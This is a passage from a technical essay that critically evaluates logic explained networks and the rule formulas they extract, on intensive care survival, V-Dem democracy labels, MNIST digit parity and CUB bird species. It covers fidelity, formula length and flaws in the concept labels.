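recover ↔ ¬liver disease ∧ ¬stroke ∧ ¬malignancy

non-recover ↔ malignancy ∨ (high age ∧ ¬normal iv_day_1)

The first formula means that patients recover if, and only if, their records show no liver disease, stroke or cancer. The second uses iv_day_1, which PhysioNet's *Clinical data from the MIMIC-II database for a case study* defines as the amount of fluid, in millilitres, that a patient received intravenously on the first day. It means that patients die if, and only if, they have cancer, or are old and received an abnormal amount of fluid that day.

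"Abnormal" includes both too little and too much fluid, which can have very different medical reasons. A patient in shock may need several litres, while doctors may restrict fluid for a patient with a failing heart. The formula also leaves out the cut-offs for "high age" and "normal", so doctors would have to look them up before applying it at the bedside.

The formulas from the other methods are longer, and some of their conditions are odd. The ψ network's formula for recovery begins with two conjunctions that share three conditions: the patient's age is not high, the hour of admission is not "normal", and the first score for organ failure is not normal. For a patient who meets all three, the formula predicts recovery if the fluid intake was normal or if the patient has cancer. The "normal" hour of admission is presumably a by-product of splitting every number into low, normal and high.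 The Bayesian rule list has a condition about the day of admission. A doctor would question such conditions immediately, which is a good argument for making formulas readable.

### Patients who satisfy both rules or neither

The formulas for recovery and non-recovery can both hold for the same patient, such as an 85-year-old who has none of the three diseases but received an abnormal amount of fluid on the first day. Neither formula holds for a 40-year-old whose only recorded illness is liver disease.

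The two formulas contain five different concepts, which have 32 possible combinations. They divide as follows:

| | satisfies "non-recover" | does not satisfy "non-recover" |
|---|---|---|
| satisfies "recover" | 1 | 3 |
| does not satisfy "recover" | 19 | 9 |

Ten of the 32 combinations get two answers or none. The share of actual patients affected could be higher or lower, because some combinations are much more common than others.

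The network assigns each patient to only one class, so one of the two formulas must fail to match its output for the 85-year-old, and the same is true for the 40-year-old. A hospital could count patients like these in its records without running the network.

Using only one of the formulas removes the contradiction, but then the prediction depends on which one the user picks. The recovery formula predicts that the 85-year-old lives and the 40-year-old dies, and the non-recovery formula predicts the opposite.

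### What the short rule costs

The table combines the results of Barbiero and colleagues with those of Ciravegna and colleagues:

| model | model accuracy | explanation accuracy | fidelity | complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entropy network | 79.05% | 66.93% | 79.11% | 3.5 |
| μ network | 80.00% | 71.84% | 88.37% | 15.8 |
| ReLU network | 80.11% | 70.28% | 75.62% | 39.5 |
| ψ network | 77.19% | 49.51% | 51.63% | 20.6 |
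| decision tree | 77.53% | 69.15% | 100% | 66.6 |
| Bayesian rule list | 76.40% | 70.59% | 100% | 57.7 |
| plain neural network | 77.81% | – | – | – |
| random forest | 78.88% | – | – | – |

The differences in model accuracy are too small to rank the models. The entropy network is 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the tree, with standard errors of 1.35 for the network and 1.45 for the tree. If the test sets did contain 890 patients, the difference is 13 or 14 patients.

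The 79% accuracy is also hard to judge, because the task description doesn't give the survival rate. If 79% of the patients survived, a rule predicting that everyone recovers would be as accurate as the network. Explanation accuracy is more informative, because a rule that never predicts death cannot score above 50%. The entropy network's formulas score 66.93%, so they identify at least some of the deaths. The ψ network's formulas score 49.51%, which is below that limit.

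The entropy network's formulas are 19 times shorter than the tree's, and their explanation accuracy is only 2.2 points lower, a difference about as large as the standard errors. But they often contradict the network they came from, while the tree's formula is the model itself. A doctor who asks why the network expects a patient to die may therefore be shown a formula that predicts recovery. If fidelity is the share of matching answers, the formula and the network disagree on about 21 of every 100 patients.

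Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity falls below 90% only on the intensive care task. They still conclude that their results make the method "a viable solution for a safe deployment" of such models. That conclusion is difficult to accept for intensive care, the only medical task among the four.

The μ network did better than the entropy network on every measure except length. Its formulas matched its own predictions for 88.37% of patients, and their consistency was 71.43%, against 28.75% for the entropy network. But the formulas averaged 15.8 terms, well above the nine or so that Barbiero and colleagues think laypeople can handle. Their paper compares the entropy network only with the ψ network, the weakest of the three other designs on this task.

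This comparison needs some caution because it combines results from two papers. One describes five-fold cross-validation and the other ten-fold, although their figures for the tree and the rule list are identical.

The μ network may have higher fidelity because its input no longer includes the dropped concepts. The ReLU network, like the entropy network, still uses concepts that its rules leave out, and its fidelity is similarly low, at 75.62%.

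### What a clinician could do with the rule

The formula could help a clinician review the model before anyone relies on it. Its three or four terms give a rough idea of what the network has learned, and an expert can check in a minute whether they make medical sense. The recovery formula, for instance, ignores age, so a clinician might ask how well the network does with very old patients who have none of the three diseases. Such a formula could also suggest questions for further research, such as whether and why fluid intake matters mainly in older patients.

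Using the rule to explain an individual patient's prediction would be a mistake without first checking that the two agree. The non-recovery formula usually cannot help on arrival, because the first day's fluid intake is known only at the end of that day. Because consistency is low, training on a slightly different set of patients could well produce a rule with different concepts.

The rule is even less suitable for choosing a treatment. Suppose a doctor gives an old patient a "normal" amount of fluid to make the second half of the non-recovery formula false. The formula's prediction would change, but the patient might be no better off. Doctors base the amount of fluid on the patient's condition, so an abnormal amount may be a sign of severe illness, which would explain both the fluid and the death.

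Doctors and families may decide against aggressive treatment for a patient with advanced cancer, and the death in the records then partly reflects that decision. If a hospital used the rule to decide who gets a bed, such patients would get even less treatment, and their deaths would seem to confirm the rule.

Answering a causal question takes more work, as the study behind the PhysioNet extract shows. In that study, Hsu and colleagues (2015) used a propensity score analysis to examine arterial catheters and mortality, according to *Clinical data from the MIMIC-II database for a case study*. Such an analysis uses the records to estimate how likely each patient was to receive a catheter, then compares patients with similar chances who did and did not receive one. Unlike rule extraction, this adjusts for recorded differences between patients, though not for unrecorded ones.

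### When the LEN imitates another model

A hospital may already have a classifier that it doesn't want to replace. For this case, Ciravegna and colleagues returned to the idea behind the 2020 ψ networks, which explained a separate classifier, and tried it on the MIMIC-II records. A black-box classifier g first learns to predict the outcome, and a LEN f then learns to reproduce g's output. The loss is the cross-entropy for two-way rules, with g's output in place of the true label. The LEN should copy even g's mistakes, because the formula is meant to describe what g does. If g gives a patient a 70% chance of recovery and the patient dies, the LEN's loss is still lowest at f = 0.7.

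The formula is now two steps away from the model it describes. It may disagree with the LEN, and the LEN may disagree with g. Ciravegna and colleagues therefore redefine two of their measures for this task. Model accuracy becomes the agreement between the LEN and g, and fidelity becomes the agreement between the formula and g. They report:

| method | model accuracy | fidelity | complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
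| μ network | 79.44% | 88.37% | 15.8 |
| ReLU network | 80.00% | 74.14% | 61.3 |
| ψ network | 76.74% | 55.72% | 24.3 |
| decision tree | 77.53% | 100% | 66.6 |
| Bayesian rule list | 77.87% | 100% | 40.5 |

These figures cannot all fit the definitions. A tree and its formula are the same thing, so they must agree with g equally often, yet the table gives 77.53% for the tree and 100% for the formula. Perhaps model accuracy still measures agreement with the true outcomes, and fidelity measures how often each formula agrees with its own model. If so, the table doesn't show how well any of the methods imitated g.

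Other figures add to the doubt. The tree's results all match those from the original task to two decimal places, which suggests that nobody retrained it on g's predictions. The μ network's explanation accuracy, fidelity, complexity and consistency are also the same in both tasks, even though its target was different.

The printed formulas do differ. Ciravegna and colleagues include these two from μ networks in a selection of their best rules:

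- trained on the true outcomes: death ↔ stroke ∧ high age ∧ ¬atrial fibrillation
- trained to imitate g: death ↔ atrial fibrillation ∧ stroke ∧ ¬high SAPS score ∧ ¬normal weight

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat. The first formula predicts death only for patients without it and the second only for patients with it, so no patient can satisfy both. The second formula also requires that the SAPS score is not high, even though a high score indicates more serious illness. g may have learned something odd about atrial fibrillation, which is the kind of discovery this arrangement is meant to allow, or the difference could be an accident of training. To find out, one would have to change the atrial fibrillation entry in some patients' records and see how this affects g's predictions.

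Both formulas predict death only for patients who had a stroke, while the entropy network's formula for non-recovery does not include stroke. A reader of all three would have trouble telling how stroke is related to survival in the records.

### Later clinical applications: asthma and tissue images

Doctors prescribe the antibody omalizumab for moderate to severe asthma when inhaled drugs are not enough. It doesn't help every patient, and doctors have no agreed way to predict whom it will help. In *A robust mRNA signature obtained via recursive ensemble feature selection*, Kidwai, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) used an entropy network to look for predictors in the blood.

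The data came from an earlier study of 40 adults with asthma, of whom 30 responded to the drug and 10 did not. They include the activity of 28,402 genes in each patient one week before treatment. The researchers used 17 healthy people as a baseline, so a rule can describe a gene as more or less active than the healthy average.

The network produced three rules for patients who respond. Each names three genes that are less active in responders than in healthy people:

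1. LOC100131780, CCDC113 and SLC26A8
2. LOC100131780, SLC26A8 and PPP1R3D
3. CCDC113, SLC26A8 and PPP1R3D

A patient who satisfies any of the three rules should respond. The rules have nine terms when joined by OR, but together they simply require that SLC26A8 and at least two of the other three genes be less active than in healthy people.

Kidwai and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 97.5%, or one error in 40 patients. Predicting that everyone responds would be correct for 75% of patients. A second algorithm, which combines eight types of classifier, reached the same accuracy with five genes, four of which also appear in the rules.

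This result is much better than the one in intensive care, but the sample is very small. Even if the genes had been fixed in advance, 39 correct predictions out of 40 would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 87% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). The researchers instead chose the genes from 28,402 candidates using the same 40 patients, which tends to make accuracy look better than it is. The overlap between the two algorithms is weak confirmation because both used these patients and could have picked up a pattern peculiar to them. Kidwai and colleagues call for validation in other patients.

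SLC26A8 appears in all three rules, but the literature that Kidwai and colleagues review connects it with sperm cells and male fertility. The gene could still be a useful marker, because a marker only has to vary with the response to the drug, but that would not make it a target for treatment.

*Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (2023) applies a LEN to images of tissue. A separate network converts each image into a graph, a set of connected points, and classifies it. An algorithm then sorts the network's internal values into clusters, and the LEN explains each classification by which clusters are present or absent. These clusters replace named concepts such as "stroke" or "high age", so a pathologist has to work out what each cluster means before the LEN's formula is useful.

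## Political regimes and digit parity: two tasks with a known answer

Formulas for political regimes and digit parity are easier to judge than formulas for intensive care survival, where nobody knows the true rule to compare them against. The political scientists who built the regime data published the formula behind the label, and everyone knows which digits are even.

### From 483 indicators to one label

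The regime data come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a database with three levels. The bottom level has 483 indicators, such as media bias, bans on parties and the independence of the high court. The middle level has 82 indices, such as freedom of expression and equality before the law. The top level has five indices, which measure how far a country is an electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative or egalitarian democracy. The task is to separate electoral democracies from other regimes, using a label that Ciravegna and colleagues take from the top level.

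Barbiero and colleagues chain two classifiers and extract formulas only from the second. The first predicts the 82 indices from the 483 indicators, and the second predicts the label from the indices. Ciravegna and colleagues call such chains "cascading" LENs and point out that every network in the chain can have its own formulas, because the values passed between them have names. A user can also correct a predicted index and see whether the label changes.

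Substituting the first network's formulas into the second's gives a rule about the indicators. Suppose the second network requires clean elections, elected officials and an active civil society. Suppose also that the first network's formulas are these (invented) ones:

- clean elections ↔ no vote buying ∧ no intimidation
- elected officials ↔ elected legislature
- active civil society ↔ regular consultation ∨ many voluntary groups

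The combined rule in disjunctive normal form has two conjunctions of four terms each, so three terms have become eight. Disagreements between the formulas and their networks also add up. If each of the three formulas matches its network in 95% of cases, all three match in between 85% and 95% of cases, and the second network's formula then adds its own errors.

### The two formulas

Barbiero and colleagues print these formulas from their first run:

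electoral democracy ↔ clean elections ∧ elected officials ∧ civil society participation

non-electoral democracy ↔ ¬clean elections ∨ ¬elected officials ∨ ¬civil society participation ∨ ¬equal access ∨ ¬equal distribution

"Equal access" means that political power doesn't depend on gender, wealth or social group. "Equal distribution" covers health, education and welfare.

The second formula is not the negation of the first, because it has two extra conditions. Every country satisfies at least one of the formulas, but some satisfy both. A country with clean elections, elected officials, an active civil society and very unequal schools is an electoral democracy by the first formula and a non-electoral one by the second. Three of the 32 combinations of the five concepts satisfy both formulas.

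### How V-Dem defines an electoral democracy

The V-Dem Institute's *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (2021), which describes the version of the data used in the experiment, lists five components of the electoral democracy index: clean elections, elected officials, freedom of expression, freedom of association, and suffrage. Two of the three terms in the formula for electoral democracies are therefore part of the label's definition, so no neural network is needed to discover, for example, that electoral democracies have clean elections.

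Civil society participation is not in the definition. V-Dem uses it for the participatory index, and uses equal access and equal distribution for the egalitarian one. Civil society participation may stand in for freedom of association, which the formula omits. Participation and freedom of association both rate how a country treats civil society organisations, but they use different indicators. Freedom of association includes whether the state represses these organisations, and participation includes whether policymakers consult them.

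The exact definition is not a logical formula. Fábrica de Datos Laborales' *Capítulo 9 Varietys of Democracy*, a guide to the data, gives it as

index = ½ · (product of the five components) + ½ · (weighted mean of the five components)

In the weighted mean, clean elections, expression and association count for a quarter each, and elected officials and suffrage for an eighth each. The QoG Institute's *Electoral democracy index* describes the index as a compromise between averaging and strict multiplication. Strong components can make up for a weak one in an average, but a product is low if any component is low.

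Suppose a country counts as an electoral democracy if its index is at least 0.5. Three invented countries show what happens when we round the components:

| country | clean elections | other four components | product | weighted mean | index | label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 each | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 each | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 each | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 1 |

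All five components round to 1 for both country A and country B, but the two countries have different labels, so no formula over the rounded components can classify both correctly. Country C is an electoral democracy, but the extracted formula classifies it as not one because its clean elections score rounds to 0.

Rounding may also limit the networks' accuracy. The classifiers' inputs included all five components of the definition, since each appears in the formulas that Barbiero and colleagues print for the various methods. The inputs also included the product of the components, which V-Dem calls the multiplicative polyarchy index and which appears in a formula from the Bayesian rule list. With exact values, one could calculate the label without error, yet the entropy network reached 94.51% and the plain neural network 94.53%. The tree tests every index at a threshold of exactly 0.5, which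 suggests that the indices were already zeros and ones when the second classifier received them. Mistakes by the first classifier could also explain the gap.

The definition has kept this structure. The V-Dem Institute's *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (2026) lists elected officials and both halves of the formula under electoral democracy. The database now has 531 indicators and 251 indices (V-Dem Institute, 2026), so a network trained on it today would have many more concepts to choose from.

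### How well the regime formulas do

These are the results from the two papers, which again used different numbers of splits:

| model | model accuracy | explanation accuracy | fidelity | complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entropy network | 94.51% | 89.88% | 90.90% | 3.1 |
| μ network | 90.40% | 88.18% | 94.73% | 9.1 |
| ReLU network | 92.08% | 90.21% | 96.36% | 18.4 |
| ψ network | 89.78% | 67.08% | 69.67% | 5.4 |
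| decision tree | 85.61% | 85.45% | 100% | 30.2 |
| Bayesian rule list | 91.23% | 91.21% | 100% | 145.7 |
| plain neural network | 94.53% | – | – | – |
| random forest | 93.08% | – | – | – |

The entropy network's formulas are 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the rule list's but have about 143 fewer terms. The tree's formulas are longer and less accurate.

The formulas are less convincing as a description of the network. If fidelity is the share of matching answers, the network and its formulas disagree in about 9.1 of 100 cases. Explanation accuracy is close to ordinary accuracy on these data, so we can use it to estimate which is right in those cases. The network is right in 4.6 more cases out of 100 than the formula, which means it is right in about 6.9 of the 9.1 disagreements and the formula in about 2.2. The network is therefore usually right when the two disagree, but the formula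 can't explain the network's answer in those cases.

The high temperature τ probably contributes to these disagreements. In the entropy layer, a concept whose weight sum γ is 10 below the largest has a score of e^(−10/τ). This score is less than one in a million at τ = 0.7, the setting for intensive care, but 0.14 at τ = 5, the setting for regimes. The regime network can therefore use freedom of expression, freedom of association and dozens of other indices that its formula leaves out.

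Other methods recovered more of the definition. Ciravegna and colleagues list this μ network formula among their best:

electoral democracy ↔ expression ∧ association ∧ clean elections ∧ elected officials ∧ equality before the law

It contains four of the five components, all but suffrage, and one index from outside the definition. The formulas they print for the ReLU network, the ψ network and the rule list also omit suffrage. If most countries in the data have broad suffrage, it does little to separate the two classes, so a classifier can ignore it.

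### Does the entropy penalty select the concepts?

Barbiero and colleagues repeated the regime experiment with three temperatures τ and four penalty weights λ. The average numbers of terms were:

| | λ = 10⁻⁶ | λ = 10⁻⁵ | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 4 | 1.70 | 2.50 | 3.10 | 2.00 |
| τ = 5 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 3.25 | 2.00 |
| τ = 6 | 3.30 | 2.70 | 1.80 | 2.12 |

The formulas show no trend toward getting shorter as λ increases, although a larger λ should shorten them by making the network concentrate on fewer concepts. Averaged over the temperatures, the lengths are 2.50, 2.27, 2.72 and 2.04 terms from left to right. The standard errors go up to 0.92, and the main experiment gave 3.10 terms where this one gave 1.60, a difference almost as large as any in the table.

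The formulas were slightly more accurate at the largest λ, averaging 89.8% compared with 87.7% to 88.4% at the other three values. This could be a small benefit of the penalty or chance.

The penalty may be too small to matter. With 82 concepts, the entropy for one class cannot exceed ln 82, or about 4.41, so the penalty cannot exceed 4.41λ per class. At the λ of 10⁻⁵ used in the main experiment, that is 0.000044, or 0.000088 for both classes. Going from an equal spread over all 82 concepts to a single concept would reduce the loss by less than it would rise if the probability given to the true class fell from 95% to 94.9%. Even at λ = 10⁻³, the largest possible reduction would only offset a fall from 95% to about 94.2%.

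So the softmax weighting may do most of the selecting instead. The layer multiplies each concept by its score, which also scales the error signal that reaches the concept's weights in the linear map. Under plain gradient descent, a concept with a higher score would therefore learn faster than one with a lower score, even without a penalty. Weight decay then shrinks the weights of concepts that the error signal doesn't reinforce. The steps after training can shorten the formula further.

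The size of the penalty alone doesn't determine its effect, because Barbiero and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients. This weakens the advantage of the leading concepts. It also allows a tiny penalty to move a weight noticeably if the error term hardly affects that weight.

The direct test would be to train with λ = 0 on the same splits and compare formula lengths, but the smallest λ in the grid is 10⁻⁶. The plain neural network in the results cannot replace this test, because Barbiero and colleagues describe it as having an ordinary linear first layer and report no formulas for it.

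In the toy experiment with XOR and OR, the entropy penalty removed a feature that L1 had kept. But that network trained for 18,000 epochs on eight rows it could fit perfectly, so even a weak penalty had time to have an effect. The regime networks trained for at most 200 epochs and never fitted their data that well. The evidence for the entropy penalty on the regime task is weak, but the claim that the method finds short formulas does not depend on it.

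### Fifty terms for an even digit

The second task uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. A ResNet10 image network, the concept predictor, gives each image ten scores, one for each digit. The entropy network uses these scores to classify the digit as even or odd. The extracted formula explains only this last step, not how the ResNet10 recognises a 4.

The printed formula for "even" has five conjunctions, one for each even digit. The first is

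zero ∧ ¬one ∧ ¬two ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬four ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬six ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬eight ∧ ¬nine

The others have the same form, so the formula has 50 terms. It had this length in all five runs. The network's accuracy is 99.81%, the formulas' explanation accuracy is 99.62%, and their fidelity is 99.63%.

Almost anyone asked to define an even digit would give a much shorter formula:

even ↔ zero ∨ two ∨ four ∨ six ∨ eight

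If exactly one digit is present, only ten combinations of concepts can occur. Both formulas are true for the five even digits and false for the five odd ones, so they give the same answer every time.

The extraction misses the short formula because it treats the other 1,014 combinations as false instead of leaving them unspecified. Quine–McCluskey cannot shorten the result because it merges two conjunctions only when they differ in one concept, and any two of these five differ in two. Changing a 0 into a 2, for example, switches "zero" off and "two" on.

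Oddly, the regime formulas did not have this problem. The five-term formula for non-electoral democracies is true for 31 of the 32 combinations of its concepts. The stated procedure could produce this formula only if all 31 occurred in the data. Perhaps they did, or perhaps the software's simplification filled in some that were missing. If it did fill them in, the same simplification could have reduced the digit formula from 50 terms to five.

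### Five concepts are enough

The network kept all ten digits, but it needed only five. If it uses only the odd ones, every image of an even digit has five zeros, and the truth table has a single row with output 1:

even ↔ ¬one ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬nine

Ciravegna and colleagues report this formula for a μ network. It is one of their best and is not typical, since the μ network's formulas for this task averaged 80.5 terms.

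No correct formula for digit parity can use fewer than five concepts. A formula with four or fewer would leave out at least six digits, and it would give the same answer for all of them because every concept it uses would be 0. Only five digits are even and five are odd, so those left out would include at least one of each, and the formula would misclassify at least one digit.

The length of the formula also depends on which five concepts the network keeps. If it kept only the even digits, the same extraction would give five conjunctions of five terms for "even", or 25 terms in all. Both choices have the same entropy, ln 5, when the weight is spread equally. The penalty favours few concepts, which does not always produce the shortest formula.

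The entropy penalty had almost no influence in this experiment. Barbiero and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 10⁻⁷, the lowest value among the four tasks. Moving from ten equally weighted concepts to five would lower the entropy from ln 10 to ln 5 and reduce the loss by only about 0.00000007 per class. They chose λ by searching for high model and explanation accuracy, and neither measure takes formula length into account.

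### Exclusive OR and images with two digits

Barbiero and colleagues write that their method is the only one to match the logically correct answer, which they state with exclusive OR:

even ↔ zero ⊕ two ⊕ four ⊕ six ⊕ eight

A chain of exclusive ORs is true when an odd number of its parts are true. When exactly one digit is present, this is the same as an ordinary OR. For other combinations, the four formulas for "even" come apart:

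| digits present | 50-term formula | ordinary OR | no odd digit | exclusive OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| combinations accepted, out of 1,024 | 5 | 992 | 32 | 512 |

So the extracted formula is equivalent to the exclusive OR only under the same condition as the short formulas. In disjunctive normal form, the exclusive OR of five digits would have 16 conjunctions of five terms each, or 80 terms. The claim that only this formula matches also holds at most for the methods in that paper. Ciravegna and colleagues report the same 50-term formula for a ReLU network, and the μ network's five-term formula is just as correct for single digits.

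The ψ network's formulas fail on this task. Their explanation accuracy is only 65.64%, even though the network classifies 99.79% of the images correctly. The formula for "even" begins with a conjunction that requires the image to be a 0, a 3, a 4, a 6 and a 9 all at once, which no digit can satisfy.

Uncertain scores can still produce combinations other than the ten normal ones. If an untidy digit gets 0.45 for "three" and 0.45 for "eight", all ten concepts round to 0. The 50-term formulas for "even" and "odd" are then both false, although the network still has to choose a class. Such images probably account for much of the 0.37% by which fidelity falls short of 100%. They would test the four formulas better than ordinary digits do, because the formulas differ only on such images.

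Misread digits are less of a problem. If the concept predictor confidently mistakes a 3 for a 5, the network and the formula both still output "odd". The high accuracy on parity therefore doesn't mean that the concept predictions are equally accurate.

### Finding parity without labels

Ciravegna and colleagues also tried the digit task without telling the LEN what to predict. They gave it twelve concepts, the ten digits plus "even" and "odd", and trained it to sort the images into two groups by maximising mutual information, as in the 2020 work on ψ networks. They then checked whether the groups matched even and odd digits:

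| network | accuracy | complexity | consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ network | 99.90% | 2.00 | 100% |
| μ network | 94.91% | 2.30 | 35% |
| ReLU network | 96.87% | 2.15 | 45% |

The ψ network did best, although its formulas were by far the worst when it had labels. It consistently described the groups with only "even" and "odd", while the other two networks sometimes used other concepts. Its severe pruning is an advantage when the answer needs only two concepts.

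However, two of the twelve inputs already encode parity, so the networks did not have to learn what it is. These inputs are why parity stands out among the 126 ways to divide ten digits into two groups of five. A method that only looks for balanced groups could have found any of them.

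## Bird species: rules on top of predicted visual concepts

In the fourth task, the network identifies the species of a bird in a photograph. As with the digits, the entropy network receives only the scores from a concept predictor. Here the concepts are the colours, patterns and shapes of body parts. These are harder to predict than whether a digit is a 7, and a branch can hide them from view.

The photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), the standard visual benchmark for concept bottleneck models, which is also used to test the logic-gate layers described later. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, about 59 each. For each photograph, a single online worker marked which of 312 attributes were present. These marks are noisy, so Barbiero and colleagues replaced them with labels for whole species, as Koh and colleagues had done. They counted an attribute as present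 in a species if it was marked in at least half of that species' photographs, and dropped every attribute present in fewer than ten species, which left 108 concepts.

### One row per species

Every photograph of a species therefore has the same 108 labels. If workers marked a white belly in 30 of a species' 59 photographs, all 59 get the label "white belly", including those that show the bird from behind. If they marked it in only 29, none of the photographs gets the label. The concept labels amount to a table with one row for each species, and an extracted rule describes one row.

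These are four of the rules:

- yellow-headed blackbird ↔ yellow forehead ∧ black as main colour
- black-billed cuckoo ↔ grey legs ∧ brown crown
- red-winged blackbird ↔ black belly ∧ multicoloured wings ∧ ¬white wings
- black-footed albatross ↔ bill about as long as head ∧ solid wing pattern ∧ ¬grey upper tail ∧ ¬white belly ∧ ¬rounded wings ∧ ¬black bill

The first rule is close to what a birdwatcher would say. The second leaves out the black bill that gives the black-billed cuckoo its name, although the rule for the yellow-billed cuckoo excludes a black bill.

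The third rule is wrong for female red-winged blackbirds, which are brown and streaked. Photographs of females are still labeled "black belly" in the training data, so a concept predictor that has learned its labels well will give that concept a high score for them. The network and the formula can then both identify a female correctly on the basis of a black belly that she visibly doesn't have.

Labels of this kind also make short rules easy to find. No single concept can pick out a species, because each is present in at least ten, but two are often enough. If two unrelated concepts each occur in ten of the 200 species, an average of only about 0.5 species have both. A rule for a bird species has to single out only one row, whereas a rule for patient recovery may have to cover many combinations, because patients who recover can differ in almost every respect.

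### How well the bird rules do

Barbiero and colleagues report these results:

| model | model accuracy | explanation accuracy | fidelity | complexity | training and extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entropy network | 92.95% | 95.24% | 99.86% | 3.74 | 172 s |
| decision tree | 81.62% | 89.36% | 100% | 45.92 | 8 s |
| Bayesian rule list | 90.79% | 96.02% | 100% | 8.87 | 264,678 s |
| random forest | 91.88% | – | – | – | – |
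| image network | 93.10% | – | – | – | – |

The image network is a ResNet10 that predicts the species directly from the photograph. It is only 0.15 percentage points more accurate than the entropy network, less than its standard error of 0.51, so predicting the species through concepts barely reduced accuracy.

The rule list is the closest competitor. Its formulas are slightly more accurate than the entropy network's and, at 8.87 terms, short enough for laypeople by Barbiero and colleagues' standard. Its main drawback is the time it takes. The entropy network's fidelity looks nearly perfect, but how good it is depends on how Barbiero and colleagues averaged it over 200 rare classes.

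### An accuracy that is hard to explain

Other researchers have reported much lower accuracy on these birds. The best bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues classified 80% of the photographs correctly. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports 75.4% to 78.8% for four bottleneck models. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured 72.6% for another such model.

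The choice of image network makes the gap more puzzling. Koh and colleagues started from Inception-v3, a large network already trained on other photographs. Barbiero and colleagues trained the smaller ResNet10 from scratch, which one would expect to work less well with so few pictures of each species.

The amount of training data may explain part of the difference. The usual split has 4,796 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing. Five-fold cross-validation leaves up to 9,430 for training, about twice as many. The extra data should help, but it seems unlikely by itself to cut the error rate from 17.5% for Koh and colleagues' standard network to 6.9% for the ResNet10.

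Another possibility is that the training and test photographs overlapped. If the researchers trained one ResNet10 first and divided only its outputs into five parts, the network would have been trained on many of the test photographs and could predict their concepts almost perfectly. Barbiero and colleagues do not say which photographs they used to train the ResNet10, so this is a guess. A difference in scoring is less likely. If they had averaged yes-or-no decisions over the 200 species, almost any model would score above 99%.

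The comparison between the entropy network, the tree and the rule list is probably still fair, because all three work from concept scores. But there is no good basis for expecting 93% on new photographs without repeating the experiment on the usual split.

### Is the rule true of the bird in the picture?

Saralajew and colleagues compared the species labels with the workers' original marks, using the 112 concepts that Koh and colleagues had kept. The labels and marks agree for about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Keeping only the marks that workers were sure of raises agreement to about 84%, so uncertain marks are not the main cause of disagreement. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw something that the species label rules out.

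If each term has an 82% chance of matching the worker's mark, independently of the others, a rule with 3.74 terms matches completely in roughly 48% of the species' photographs (0.82^3.74). The real figure may be higher, because some of the workers' marks are wrong. For example, one photograph in the audit shows only a bird's head, but the worker marked concepts for its body and tail.

The 82% also casts doubt on high concept accuracies. A concept predictor that reported exactly what the workers saw would match the species labels 82% of the time, but the predictors of Koh and colleagues matched them about 97% of the time. To reach 97%, a predictor has to give the right score for parts that the photograph doesn't show, which requires recognising the species from the rest of the bird.

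In the extreme case, a network could identify the species by any means, look up its row in the table and reach 100% concept accuracy without examining the bird's legs or wings. A rule on top of such a network would be circular, because it would infer the species from concepts, such as grey legs, that the network had inferred from the species.

To measure how well the concepts alone identify a species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' marks for each photograph. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds. This isn't a strict upper limit, because the marks are noisy and a network may detect shades of colour that "present" and "absent" don't capture. Still, accuracies of 70% or 90% must rest partly on information that the marks don't contain.

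### Legs that the network finds on the head

Saralajew and colleagues also examined which part of the image a concept score depends on. They built a concept predictor that computes each score from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, so that they could trace the score to the patch that produced it. They then checked how often this patch was close to the body part in the concept's name:

| body part | trained on species labels | trained on labels for each photograph |
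|---|---|---|
| head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| body | 18% | 46% |
| wing | 21% | 39% |
| tail | 1% | 8% |
| leg | 3% | 4% |

When labels were assigned by species, the predictor mostly used the head to predict labels for the body, wings and tail, because the head is the best clue to the species and the species determines every label. Training on labels for each photograph reduced this tendency, but tails and legs remained difficult, perhaps because they are small.

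The audit did not include Barbiero and colleagues' ResNet10, but that network learned from the same kind of labels. If it behaves the same way, its prediction of "grey legs" in the cuckoo's rule may be based on the bird's head.

Backgrounds can mislead a concept predictor as well. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They gave each species its own type of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The bottleneck models got about 7% of concepts wrong, compared with 3% on the original photographs, and misidentified 48% to 50% of the birds. The standard network misidentified 63%.

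Such errors do not show up in a formula. The step from concepts to species does not change when the scenes do, so the formula and its fidelity could stay the same while the predictions became much worse.

Letting users correct the concepts does not fully solve the problem. When Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the correct values, their models identified substantially more birds. But these correct values were the species labels, so each correction also gave the model a clue to the answer. They call the results optimistic partly for this reason, and they restricted the corrections to concepts visible in the photograph.

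### Concept leakage

A concept score can also carry information about the class that the concept's name does not convey. Researchers call this concept leakage. Scores of 0.6 and 0.9 for "grey legs" both round to "true", but the difference between them may help a classifier tell two species apart.

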